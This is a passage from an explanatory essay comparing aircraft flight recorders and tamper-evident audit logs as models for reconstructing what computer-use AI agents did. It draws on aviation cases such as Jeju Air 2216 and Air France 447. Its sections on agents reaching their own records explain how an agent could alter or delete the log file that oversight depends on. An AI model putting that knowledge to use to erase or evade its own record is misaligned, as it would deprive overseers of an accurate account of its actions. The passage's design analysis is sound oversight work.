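# Flight Recorders and Tamper-Evident Logs as Models for Reconstructing What a Computer-Use Agent Did

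## Flight recorders, audit logs and agents that operate a computer

A computer-use agent consists of an AI model and the software that runs it, and it operates a computer through the screen, keyboard, command line or files. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent opens programs, clicks, types, runs commands and edits documents until the model reports that it has finished. If the session goes wrong, or the computer's owner wants to know what changed, someone has to reconstruct what the agent did from whatever evidence remains.

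Two older fields have established ways of keeping such evidence. Aircraft carry flight recorders, which store measurements and cockpit sound for accident investigators. Computer systems keep audit logs, which are running lists of events. Some of these logs are tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes to the entries, though not necessarily prevent them. Many people already use computer-use agents, so how well either model fits these agents is a practical question.

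OpenAI released Codex, its agent for coding and office work, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put its weekly users above 5 million in June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers. By the end of September, OpenAI was counting more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and its sister product ChatGPT Work together, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The two figures cover different sets of products, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, and neither separates people who run an agent on their own machine from those whose tasks run on OpenAI's servers. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submit at least one task that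 would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Someone who runs three agents for an afternoon does not watch every click and will depend on a record to find out what happened.

### The agent loop

A model only takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs software called a harness to operate a computer. The harness passes messages between the model and the computer, runs the model's tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as a command to execute or a point on the screen to click. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness to the hands on the keyboard and mouse.

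Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model will see: standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment (including the working folder and the agent's permissions) and the user's request. It sends this to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call.
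3. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it on the computer.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, uses the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Partway through, after a screenshot of the desktop, the model replies that it will open the web browser and includes a click at the coordinates 512, 742 and a request for another screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the screen and sends the image back. One reply can also contain a short sequence of actions, such as clicking near the top of the screen, typing "pictures of cats" and taking a screenshot. The harness runs these in order and, if one fails, skips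 the rest and reports them as not executed.

Anthropic asks developers to return an image only for screenshots and zooms. For a click or a keystroke, the text "OK" is enough. If a log holds only the coordinates and the "OK", investigators can tell that the harness reported a click, but they need a screenshot from the same moment to tell which button was under the pointer.

The model's context can't serve as a log either. Every model has a limit on how much it can take in at once, so when a Codex session grows past a set threshold, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. Bolin explains that one of these items preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation in encrypted form, which an outside reader cannot open. A full account of a long session therefore requires a separate file that the harness does not condense. What the harness records depends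 on its developers' choices, and those choices can affect products beyond Codex. 赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, reported in September that OpenAI had released the Codex harness as open source and that it also runs ChatGPT Work and Dots, the company's always-on personal agents.

### Where the effects land

Each turn of the loop ends with a message to the user, for instance that the agent has added the requested file. The more important output is often the change on the computer, as Bolin points out about code. The loop as he describes it has no step that checks the message against the change.

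A side effect is a change the agent makes, on the computer or elsewhere, beyond the result it was asked for. In the cat example, the result is one image file on the desktop. The side effects include new entries in the browser's history, cookies from the sites the agent visited, a second copy of the image in the downloads folder and any setting the agent altered. Most side effects are harmless. A residual side effect is one that remains after the task has ended or after the user has removed the agent.

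OpenAI's guide lists actions for which developers should make the agent stop and ask the user, and the list shows reasonably well what an agent can affect. The agent can delete, move or rename files on the local disk and in cloud storage. It can also affect the computer's settings, including its network and security configuration and its password. The list groups credentials, such as API keys (secret strings that let a program use an account), with account permissions and sharing settings. Installed software includes downloaded programs, scripts and browser extensions. On remote services, the agent can send messages, submit forms, take out subscriptions and confirm payments.

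OpenAI's list does not include scheduled tasks, which are commands that the operating system runs at a set time or at every start-up, using tools such as cron on Linux or Task Scheduler on Windows. An agent with access to a command line may be able to create one, and the command can then run days or weeks later without the model or the harness.

An investigator needs to know where an agent's actions took effect. An altered file or a scheduled task is on the computer, where the investigator can find it later. A payment or a sent email is in another organisation's systems, and wiping the computer neither reveals nor reverses it. A new API key may exist in both places, as text in a local file and as a standing permission at the service that issued it.

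### The flight recorder

A flight recorder is usually two devices. The flight data recorder stores measured values such as altitude, control positions and system states, and the cockpit voice recorder stores crew speech, radio traffic and other cockpit sound. Engineers had built data recorders before the Second World War. In France in 1939, François Hussenot and Paul Beaudouin made one that traced readings on photographic film with a beam of light, but the film could be used only once and the device was limited to test flights. David Warren, a fuel scientist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, had the idea of recording cockpit sound for accident investigators. In 1953, while working on the crash of a de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, he remembered a miniature voice recorder he had seen at a trade show. He reasoned that a recording that survived a crash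 might reveal the cause. He proposed the idea in a 1954 report and built a prototype in 1956. It used a magnetic medium that could be erased and re-recorded continuously, which made it practical for routine flights. Aviation authorities showed little interest until 1958, when the secretary of the British Air Registration Board visited the laboratory and arranged a demonstration in Britain. Britain began to make data recorders compulsory on large airliners in 1965, and later recorders had housings that could withstand a crash and fire.

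Other industries have since adopted similar recorders. Road vehicles carry event data recorders, and operators of gas and electricity networks use data loggers. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed a draft standard for a recorder in robots that interact with people. The design is a useful comparison for computer-use agents because it applies the aviation model to a machine that makes decisions in software.

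### The audit log

An audit log, or audit trail, is a time-ordered list of events on a computer system, such as who logged in, which file a program opened, and which command ran and whether it succeeded. The term comes from bookkeeping, where an auditor follows a sum in the accounts back to the receipt. Audit trails became part of computer security once many people shared one machine and its operators needed to hold individuals to account for what they did there. In 1980 the American consultant James Anderson proposed that security officers examine audit trails systematically for signs of misuse, including by people with legitimate access. The US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computers, first issued in 1983, required systems in all but the lowest classes to keep an audit trail of access to protected data and guard it against modification and destruction. Because that protection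 was part of the system itself, anyone who gained full control of the machine could, in principle, get past it and rewrite the trail, a weakness that tamper-evident logs address.

They do so with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice it changes if the data change. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

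Suppose an agent's log has three lines:

- 10:02, opened browser
- 10:03, saved cat.png
- 10:04, deleted notes.txt

The keeper of the log computes a hash of all three lines and gives it to a colleague. That evening someone changes "deleted" to "opened" in the last line. When the colleague computes the hash again, the value differs from the one on file, so the colleague knows that the log has changed, though not where or by whose hand. This is what makes the log tamper-evident. Had the values matched, the colleague would have had good reason to trust the log's integrity, the property that stored entries have not changed since they were written. Much depends on the colleague holding the hash. If it had stayed beside the log, whoever edited the line could have replaced the hash as well. (Longer logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.)

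A log is complete if every relevant event has an entry, and hashing does not ensure this. If the agent also deleted budget.xlsx at 10:05 and the harness did not log the deletion, the colleague's check still succeeds, because the log has integrity even though it omits the event the owner most needs to know about.

The robot standard from Winfield and colleagues uses a similar-looking but weaker check, giving each record a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash function. It catches accidental damage, for instance from a faulty memory chip, but offers little protection against deliberate edits, because whoever edits the record can compute a new checksum.

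### Three properties to look for

Whether flight recorders and tamper-evident logs can serve as models for computer-use agents depends on three properties: write-once capture, independence from the recorded system, and the ability to reconstruct events after an incident.

Write-once capture means that nobody can change or delete an entry once it is stored, either permanently or for a fixed period. Flight recorders have this property only in part. They record in a loop, so new material replaces the oldest. One early cockpit recorder design, for which the Lockheed engineer Edmund Boniface sought a patent in 1963, also had a switch that let the pilot erase the sound after a safe landing. The robot standard uses a loop too, and once the store is full, the next entry overwrites record 1. In an air accident, the decisive events usually come near the end of the recording, but an agent's scheduled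 task may do its damage three weeks after the session that created it, and by then a loop could have overwritten the entries that explain it.

Independence means that the recorded system cannot change what the recorder has stored, and that the record survives if the system fails. Winfield and colleagues require data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, and they note that even letting the robot consult its recorder to answer a user's question would breach the principle. But their draft also allows the recorder to be a software module alongside the robot's control system, which is much less separate than a sealed box in an aircraft's tail. Computer-use agents usually have even less separation, because the harness that carries out their actions also writes the record. The alternative is an outside record, written by a component that neither the agent nor its harness can alter.

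Reconstruction is the purpose of the other two. An investigator should be able to use the surviving evidence to establish the order of the agent's actions, connect them to changes on the computer and elsewhere, and partly explain why the model took them. The explanation is the hardest part to guarantee by rule. The robot standard makes the field for a decision and its reason optional, so a robot could comply fully without recording why it moved.

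### An agent that can reach its own record, and a user who can remove it

A flight crew cannot use the aircraft's controls to edit individual readings in the recorder's memory, but a computer-use agent can often edit its own record, because that record may be an ordinary file on the machine it operates. With a command line and the user's permissions, the agent can change or delete whatever the user can. It could also destroy a log accidentally by running a command that clears old files to free disk space. Developers can restrict the agent with a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program may use. But the Codex sandbox, as Bolin describes it, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from other sources run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

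The other complication is that the user can delete the logs. Regulators require airlines to carry flight recorders, but the owner of a personal computer can uninstall an agent on the day of an incident, quite possibly because of it. Uninstalling the agent may delete the harness's logs while leaving the agent's changes in place. Sensible precautions can have the same effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to run agents in an isolated environment such as a container, a sealed-off workspace within the computer, and OpenAI's sample command starts the container with an option that deletes it when it stops. The browser history, downloads and any logs stored only in the container are then lost, but an email the agent sent or a key it created at a remote service remains. The vendor may not have a copy either. Bolin writes that for customers who have opted into what OpenAI calls zero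 data retention, the company keeps a decryption key but not the data.

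## How a flight recorder captures data and survives the aircraft

A flight recorder is harder to tamper with than an agent's log file, but it relies on the aircraft for its measurements and usually for its power, and it routinely overwrites its oldest data. Investigators lost evidence to both weaknesses in 2024. In January, overwriting erased the cockpit audio from an Alaska Airlines flight, and in December, both recorders on a Jeju Air flight stopped about four minutes before it crashed.

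### From a sensor to protected memory

An altitude reading, for example, starts with outside air entering static ports, which are small openings in the fuselage. An air data computer converts the air pressure into a height in feet for the pilots' displays and the autopilot. A copy of this value goes to the flight data acquisition unit, which gathers readings from all over the aircraft and arranges them in a fixed order. The unit sends the ordered stream to the recorder, which is usually in the tail and writes the data to memory chips inside an armoured and insulated capsule.

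The ARINC 717 standard defines the format of that stream. Its basic unit is a 12-bit word, which can take any of 4,096 values. The acquisition unit sends the same number of words every second, and one second's words make up a subframe. Four subframes make a four-second frame. The first word of each subframe contains a fixed pattern that marks the start of the subframe and identifies which of the four it is. Each remaining word is a numbered slot, which engineers assign to a measurement when they set up the system for a particular aircraft type.

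The number of slots determines how often the recorder samples a measurement. US rules require pressure altitude once a second, so altitude needs a slot in every subframe. Vertical acceleration changes quickly in turbulence or a hard landing, so it needs eight evenly spaced slots per second. A value that hardly changes, such as the date, can share a slot with others and appear once every 16 frames, or about once a minute. An event that begins and ends between two samples may not appear in the recording.

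The 12-bit word also limits precision. If one word covers altitudes from 1,000 feet below sea level to 50,000 feet above it, each step is about 12 feet. Engineers who want finer steps spread the altitude over two words.

The first recorders on US jet airliners stored about five measurements, among them altitude, airspeed and heading. US regulations now require at least 88, up from 29 before 2002, and some aircraft record more than a thousand. Even so, the data take up little space. Twenty-five hours is 90,000 seconds. At 256 words per second, the recorder needs 256 × 12 × 90,000 = 276,480,000 bits, or about 35 megabytes, which is the size of a few photographs from a modern phone. The requirement grows in proportion to the word rate:

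| Words per second | Bits per second | Storage for 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 768 | 8.6 megabytes |
| 256 | 3,072 | 34.6 megabytes |
| 1,024 | 12,288 | 138.2 megabytes |

Sound takes more room than flight data. A cockpit voice recorder typically has four channels, which record the crew's headsets and an area microphone on the overhead panel. If each channel used 64,000 bits per second, the rate of a traditional digital telephone line, 25 hours of sound would fill about 2.9 gigabytes. That is about 80 times as much as flight data at 256 words per second, but it would still fit on a cheap memory card.

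Investigators use cockpit recordings for more than speech. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) that engine noise, stall warnings, landing gear movement and clicks help them work out engine speed, system failures and the timing of events.

### Recording in a loop

Early data recorders were roughly write-once. In many of them, a stylus scratched lines into a moving strip of metal foil, and nobody could smooth the foil out and record a different flight on it. But someone had to notice when the strip ran out. On the Avianca Boeing 707 that crashed at Cove Neck, New York, in 1990, the foil had run out at some earlier date and someone had taped it in place. A Lockheed Electra that crashed at Reno in 1985 had flown for 117 hours after its recorder reached the end of the tape.

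Flight recorders record in a loop, so no one has to replace the tape or memory when it fills up. Magnetic tape recorders erased old material as they recorded new, and solid-state recorders do the same on memory chips. Erasure can fail, as it did on a China Eastern flight in 1993, when the voice recorder recorded new sound over old without removing it and left an unusable mixture. Ordinary checks by crews and mechanics could not have revealed the fault.

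The crew cannot rewrite an entry in a modern recorder, but the recorder eventually overwrites it. How soon this happens depends on how long the recorder keeps running, including time on the ground. According to the FAA, a voice recorder runs from when the aircraft powers up until the aircraft powers down or someone deactivates the recorder. US rules require data recorders to keep the last 25 hours of operation. Voice recorders kept 30 minutes when they came into use in the 1960s, and the later US requirement of two hours still applies to much of the existing fleet.

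Two hours of audio is usually enough for a crash that cuts the power, since the recording ends with the accident, but it is often too little when the aircraft lands safely and the recorder keeps running. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The pilots returned and landed, and everyone on board survived, but nobody stopped the voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop recorded over the emergency. Investigators lost the crew's conversation, the alarms and the other cockpit sounds, though the data recorder, which has a longer loop, still had the flight's measurements.

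The Alaska case was one of many. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the voice recorder had overwritten its recording. In January 2024 it told the Department of Transportation that overwriting had hampered at least 14 more investigations since 2018. These figures cover only events the NTSB investigated, so they are minimums and cannot be used to calculate a rate for all flights.

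One of these events, a near-collision at San Francisco in July 2017, prompted the NTSB to recommend 25-hour voice recorders. The crew of an Air Canada Airbus A320 lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time airline officials learned how serious the event was, the recording was gone. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the two pilots made their decisions or what they believed they were looking at.

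The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, had already adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for large commercial aircraft built from 2021 onwards. The European Union has a similar requirement. The United States followed with an act of Congress in May 2024 and the FAA's final rule of February 2026. The FAA summarised the position in August 2026 in a notice to operators, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*:

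| Aircraft under US rules | When a 25-hour voice recorder becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| New aircraft in airline service, or of an airliner type with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer passenger seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below that weight that must carry a voice recorder | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
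| Existing aircraft in airline service, or of an airliner type with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

Congress wrote the 2030 deadline into the act, so the FAA can enforce it without issuing another rule. Until then, an airliner built before May 2025 may legally keep its two-hour recorder. The FAA put the extra cost of a 25-hour unit in a new aircraft at between almost nothing and $5,209, so equipment prices do not explain the slow change for new aircraft. Replacing recorders in aircraft already in service also takes labour and time on the ground.

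The longer loop will help most when someone reports an event within a day or so. A busy airliner can run for 25 hours in less than two days, so an airline that recognises a problem a week later will still find the recording overwritten.

Many voice recorders also have an erase button, added because pilots objected to permanent recordings of their conversations. On the Boeing 737, the button works only when the aircraft is on the ground with the parking brake set and a pilot holds it down for two seconds. US design rules require manufacturers to minimise the chance that someone will press it by accident or that a crash will trigger it. A crew can therefore erase the whole recording after landing, but cannot erase it in flight or delete only part of it.

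### What the housing must withstand

EUROCAE, a European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, sets the crash tests in its standard ED-112. The FAA's standard for 25-hour voice recorders refers to the 2013 revision, ED-112A. The tests apply to the capsule that holds the memory. The rest of the recorder may break up as long as the memory remains readable.

| Hazard | Test |
|---|---|
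| Impact | 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Penetration | A 227 kg weight with a steel pin about 6 mm wide, dropped from 3 metres |
| Crushing | A load of about 2.3 tonnes for 5 minutes |
| Intense fire | 1,100 °C for 60 minutes |
| Slow fire | 260 °C for 10 hours |
| Water | The pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres, and 30 days in seawater |

A constant deceleration of 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds would stop an object travelling at about 780 kilometres per hour, close to the cruising speed of a jet. The slow fire test covers wreckage that smoulders for hours, when heat may get through insulation that protects the chips from a short, fierce fuel fire.

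The best-known evidence that these designs work came from Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Searchers recovered its recorders in 2011 from a depth of about 3,900 metres, and investigators could still read them. Other recorders have failed because they were older designs or because they faced conditions the tests don't cover. After a cargo Boeing 747 crashed at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, long exposure to extreme heat melted the tape in its voice recorder. In July 2025, a fire after the crash of an Antonov An-24 in eastern Russia destroyed the data recorder.

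A recorder that survives on the seabed must still be found before anyone can read its data. Each one carries a beacon that emits ultrasonic pulses under water, for 30 days on older units and 90 on newer ones. A cargo Boeing 737 of K2 Airways crashed in the Arabian Sea on 7 July 2026, and searchers brought up one of its recorders on 29 September, 84 days after the crash. In November they were still looking for the other recorder.

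### Separate housing, shared power

The capsule keeps the memory separate from the aircraft, and the tail is a sensible place for it because the front is usually damaged most in an impact. The separation is limited because the recorder is still inside the aircraft whose failure it has to document. When cargo broke loose on a Boeing 747 taking off from Bagram, Afghanistan, in 2013, it knocked both recorders off their racks and they stopped recording. After an Antonov An-124 crashed into a street in Irkutsk in 1997, its recorders lay in the centre of the fire.

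Flight recorders have stopped because they lost electrical power, even though their housings were intact. When an engine tore away from American Airlines Flight 191 at Chicago in 1979, the voice recorder lost power within about a second and did not record the last 31 seconds of the flight. On Swissair Flight 111 in 1998, both recorders stopped more than five and a half minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, probably because fire had damaged their power supply.

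The most important recent case is Jeju Air Flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800 that landed on its belly at Muan, South Korea, on 29 December 2024. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and 179 of the 181 people on board died. According to the *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025) from South Korea's Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board, the control tower warned the crew about birds at 08:57:50. Both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, with the aircraft at 498 feet and 161 knots. Six seconds later the crew declared an emergency. The aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57, so both recordings are missing the last four minutes and seven seconds before impact.

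The housings mostly protected the recorders. The voice recorder was recovered intact, and although the data recorder had lost a connector, NTSB specialists in Washington extracted its contents. The stored data was uncorrupted but included nothing from the period investigators most needed. The Korea Times' *Jeju Air crash investigation hits major snag* (2025) reported that, among other consequences, investigators lacked the cockpit conversation that might have explained why the crew turned back to land in the opposite direction.

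The preliminary report does not explain why the recorders stopped. A total loss of electrical power soon became a prominent theory, according to AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*. The Asia Business Daily's *'Jeju Hanggong Chamsa' Passenger Plane's Black Box Stopped* gave an early estimate that bird strikes on both engines had cut the power.

A later update from investigators complicates this. They briefed the victims' families in July 2025, then withheld the update after the families objected to it. *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (Reuters, 2025), which drew on a copy of the update, reports that the left engine shut down 19 seconds after the bird strike, while the more heavily damaged right engine was still producing enough thrust for flight. In *Jeju Air crash families denounce report blaming pilot error* (Arab News), a families'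 representative said that, in the investigators' account, the crew had meant to shut down the right engine, and that the mistake led to a total loss of power.

Each engine on a 737 drives its own generator, so a running right engine should in principle have supplied some electricity. A former NTSB investigator pointed out to Reuters that the update did not describe the state of the systems connected to either engine. The pilots' union and the families have disputed the update's emphasis on the crew. Loss of power is the best-supported explanation for why the recorders stopped, but the reason the power failed is less certain.

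### Backup batteries and what they leave out

A recorder independent power supply is a battery that keeps the voice recorder and its area microphone running for about ten minutes after the main supply fails. According to Claims Journal's *Crashed Jeju Jet’s Black Box Failure Shows Gap in Power Systems* (2025), the NTSB recommended independent power supplies in the late 1990s, and in 2008 the FAA required them on new aircraft by April 2010. The FAA rejected a requirement for older aircraft because of the cost to operators, and the NTSB later accepted that decision.

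The Jeju aircraft left the factory in 2009, a few months before the US deadline for backup power, and went first to Ryanair. South Korea introduced its own requirement in January 2018 but exempted aircraft already in the country. This one was exempt because Jeju Air had leased it in 2017. The Korea Times cited several media reports that the aircraft had no backup supply. A ten-minute battery would have covered the missing four minutes of sound.

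Many other aircraft lacked the device at the time of the crash. A ministry official told South Korean lawmakers that more than half of the country's 101 Boeing 737-800s didn't have it. Worldwide, more than 1,800 of the 737s still in passenger service, almost a quarter of the type's active fleet, had been built before 2010, according to figures in Claims Journal.

In March 2025 the South Korean transport ministry proposed requiring backup power for flight recorders on any aircraft that a national airline newly brings into service, whatever its date of manufacture. The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Implementation of Auxiliary Power Units for Black Boxes* explains that the plan exempted aircraft already in service because installing the device costs hundreds of millions of won (100 million won is roughly $70,000), requires a lengthy technical review and, for leased aircraft, needs the leasing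 company's consent. The ministry planned to pressure airlines by counting the device in safety assessments and publishing which aircraft lacked it.

Neither the US nor the South Korean requirement covers the data recorder. The usual justification, which both Korean newspapers repeat, is that an aircraft's systems stop producing signals once it loses power, so there is nothing to record. This is partly right, because a battery attached only to the data recorder would keep the memory running while the acquisition unit and most of the sensors had no power. But the aircraft is still flying, and investigators still want its speed, height and control positions. Designers could capture these by also giving backup power to the acquisition unit and a small set of sensors, at greater cost and weight.

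Some aircraft, though not the Boeing 737, have a small emergency propeller that drops into the airflow and generates electricity, which helps the voice recorder more than the data recorder. In 2020, Pakistan International Airlines Flight 8303, an Airbus A320, lost both engines and their generators after a first attempt to land on its belly. The propeller restored power to the voice recorder after eight seconds, but the data recorder stayed off for the last four minutes of the flight.

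### Circuit breakers within the crew's reach

The recorders draw their current through circuit breakers, safety switches that cut off a circuit when it overloads. Pilots can pull many breakers by hand, and in older airliners these often include the recorders' breakers, so a pilot can stop the recording. Designers have a good reason to keep breakers accessible, since a crew that smells an electrical fire may need to disconnect equipment quickly.

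SilkAir Flight 185 shows how much can depend on such a switch. The Boeing 737-300 was cruising at 35,000 feet over Sumatra on 19 December 1997 when it went into a steep dive and crashed into the Musi River, killing all 104 people on board. The voice recorder had stopped during apparently normal flight, and the data recorder had stopped about six minutes later, still before the dive.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee led the official investigation and published its final report in December 2000. The committee found no malfunction in the recorders. The evidence pointed to a loss of power, but the committee could not find out why the power had gone, and it did not determine the cause of the crash. The NTSB, which had taken part because the aircraft was American-made, disagreed in its formal comments on the report. It argued that the evidence was consistent with deliberate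 action by a pilot, most likely the captain, and that someone had probably disconnected the recorders on purpose. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury instead held the maker of a rudder control valve liable.

The recorders' different stopping times are evidence against a single electrical failure that stopped both at once, though two faults or one that spread remain possible. If a pilot did pull the breakers, the recordings could not show who did it or why, because each ended when its breaker was pulled. An investigator can still see exactly when each recording ends and check what else was happening then, which would be impossible if someone had erased the recordings without leaving a trace.

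Until recently, investigators needed crews to be able to stop a recorder, which complicates any recommendation to remove that ability. According to the FAA, one way recordings survive minor incidents is that crews deactivate the voice recorder immediately after landing, before the loop can overwrite the event. At Portland in 2024, pulling the circuit breaker in time would have saved the evidence. Twenty-five-hour recorders weaken this argument for crew access, although the fire risk remains.

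Some recorders stop working on their own, and nobody notices. A large air tanker that crashed while fighting fires in New South Wales in January 2020 carried a voice recorder with a switch designed to cut its power in a violent impact. A landing on a training flight in May 2019 had tripped the switch, and the recorder captured nothing from the fatal flight eight months later. The voice recorder on a medical Learjet that crashed in Philadelphia in January 2025 had not worked for several years. Regular test readouts are meant to catch such faults, and they protect the completeness of the record more directly than a stronger housing does.

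### Sensors that the recorder shares with the aircraft

Most of what a data recorder stores comes from instruments and computers that also help fly the aircraft, with exceptions such as an accelerometer installed specifically for the recording system. Sharing these sources saves weight and lets investigators see much of the information that the automatic systems were using. It also means that a faulty sensor sends the same wrong value to the flight controls and the recorder.

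Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia in 2018. Its left sensor gave an angle between the wing and the oncoming air about 21 degrees higher than its right sensor did, and the false reading activated software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The data recorder stored the readings from both sensors, and the difference between them exposed the fault. If it had stored only the left reading, it would have preserved a false angle and given investigators no second reading to compare it with. The harness's "OK" after an agent's click has a similar weakness when no screenshot accompanies it, because the same software performs the click and reports on it.

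The voice recorder depends less on the aircraft's computers. Its area microphone picks up engine noise, alarms and speech directly, which gives investigators a second source to compare with the computers' data. They rely heavily on such comparisons when they reconstruct a flight.

### Lost recordings and proposed remedies

After the Jeju crash, a South Korean transport official told lawmakers that missing recorder data is very rare in aviation accidents, Claims Journal reported. Lists of lost and unusable recorders contain well over a hundred cases since the 1960s, but they don't give a reliable failure rate because they are compiled from individual accident reports and leave out accidents in which the recorders worked. The lists do show that many losses were due to poor maintenance, power loss or overwriting, and not to crash damage to the memory.

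One remedy is to carry two complete recorders in different places. The Boeing 787 has a combined voice and data recorder at the front and another at the rear, and the front unit has its own backup power. When an Air India 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, India's investigators could not read the badly damaged rear unit by conventional means, but they recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio, including the accident, from the front unit. A second recorder protects the data if one location is destroyed, but it does not help if a faulty sensor feeds both recorders.

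A deployable recorder separates from the aircraft when sensors detect a crash or contact with water, then floats and transmits a distress signal. Military aircraft and some offshore helicopters carry such units, and Airbus announced in 2017 that it would offer them on long-range airliners. Boeing and other critics have objected that a unit could deploy accidentally and injure someone or damage the aircraft. A deployable recorder also needs power to keep recording until it separates, so one on the Jeju aircraft would have stopped early unless it had an independent supply.

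Streaming would send a copy of the data to the ground during the flight. Calls for it grew after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with both its recorders, which have not been found. At 256 words per second, 10,000 aircraft in the air at once would produce about 31 megabits per second in total, which a single home broadband connection can carry. Continuous cockpit audio from the same aircraft, at the rate assumed earlier, would need about 2.6 gigabits per second. The volume of flight data is therefore a weak objection to streaming, although satellite capacity is expensive and airlines would have to pay for equipment, certification and storage.

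The stronger objections concern privacy and reliability. Pilots' unions already resist wider access to cockpit sound, and a copy on a company server is easier to leak or misuse than one inside a sealed recorder. An aircraft that rolls or dives steeply may lose its satellite link when the data matter most. Some proposals would start transmission only when software detects an emergency. This reduces the cost, but the record then depends on the software detecting the emergency in time.

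Regulators have so far not asked for continuous streaming. In January 2015 the NTSB recommended that airliners on long flights over water have a tamper-resistant way to transmit enough information to locate a crash site within six nautical miles. ICAO requires large passenger aircraft to have a way to make recorder data available promptly if they are new designs submitted for certification from 2021 onwards. Manufacturers can choose between deployable recorders, streaming and other methods.

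Of the three remedies, only streaming stores a copy where neither the crash nor the crew can damage or erase it. It would preserve everything sent before a pilot pulled a breaker. But in a power failure like the one suspected at Muan, an ordinary transmitter would stop when the recorders did.

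## How investigators reconstruct an accident from recordings

After recovering a recorder whose memory survived, investigators copy the memory, convert the stored bits into measurements, align the data with the sound, compare both with other evidence and test possible explanations. Air France Flight 447 illustrates these steps well because both recorders ran until impact, yet neither stored some of the indications the pilots were looking at.

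The flight, on an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French safety investigation authority. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing everyone on board.

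### From the seabed to a readable file

Ships towing underwater microphones passed near the wreckage on 22 and 23 June 2009, when the recorders' beacons should still have been transmitting, but detected nothing. Underwater vehicles with sonar found the wreckage in April 2011, and a recovery team raised both recorders in early May.

Engineers at the BEA's laboratory cleaned the data recorder's memory board and dried it in an oven for 36 hours. They compared its electrical properties with those of reference boards and read each memory chip separately before using the manufacturer's official equipment. They began on 13 May and had about 1,300 parameters (recorded measurements and states) the next day.

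Both of the voice recorder's memory boards needed repairs. The manufacturer's equipment then produced five audio tracks that were a few dozen seconds too short and did not end with the accident. The engineers recognized that the copy was incomplete because they knew how long the tracks should be. Because the recorder works in a loop, a recording can end anywhere in the memory, and pointers mark where to start and stop reading. These pointers were inconsistent. The engineers read the raw contents of every chip, worked out the correct pointers and wrote software to put the recording back in order.

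The data recorder stores numbers without labels, so investigators need a decoding document for that particular aircraft that lists where each parameter is stored and how to convert it. For example, in a 12-bit altitude word, zero might mean 1,000 feet below sea level, with each step adding about 12.45 feet. A stored value of 3,092 would then mean 3,092 × 12.45 − 1,000, or about 37,500 feet. Someone using the wrong document could mistake the same number for a temperature.

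Investigators also need to know where a value came from. On this A330, the airspeed parameter normally held the speed shown on the left pilot's display. If that speed became invalid, the recorder substituted the speed on the right-hand display without marking the change.

### Aligning the data with the sound

To connect a pilot's words with a movement of the controls, investigators have to put the voice and data recordings on one timescale. They look for events that appear in both, such as a warning, which is a change of state in the data and a noise on the area microphone. The BEA matched several alarms, particularly the stall warning, and aligned the recordings to within about a tenth of a second.

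The audio also filled gaps in the data. Soon after the autopilot disconnected, the voice recorder picked up two bursts of the stall warning, lasting 0.9 and 0.4 seconds, which were too short to show up in the data recorder's stall-warning parameter. These bursts may have led the pilots to distrust the warning when it returned 38 seconds later.

Other computers recovered from the seabed held fault messages without accurate times. Investigators dated these by matching them to the two recordings.

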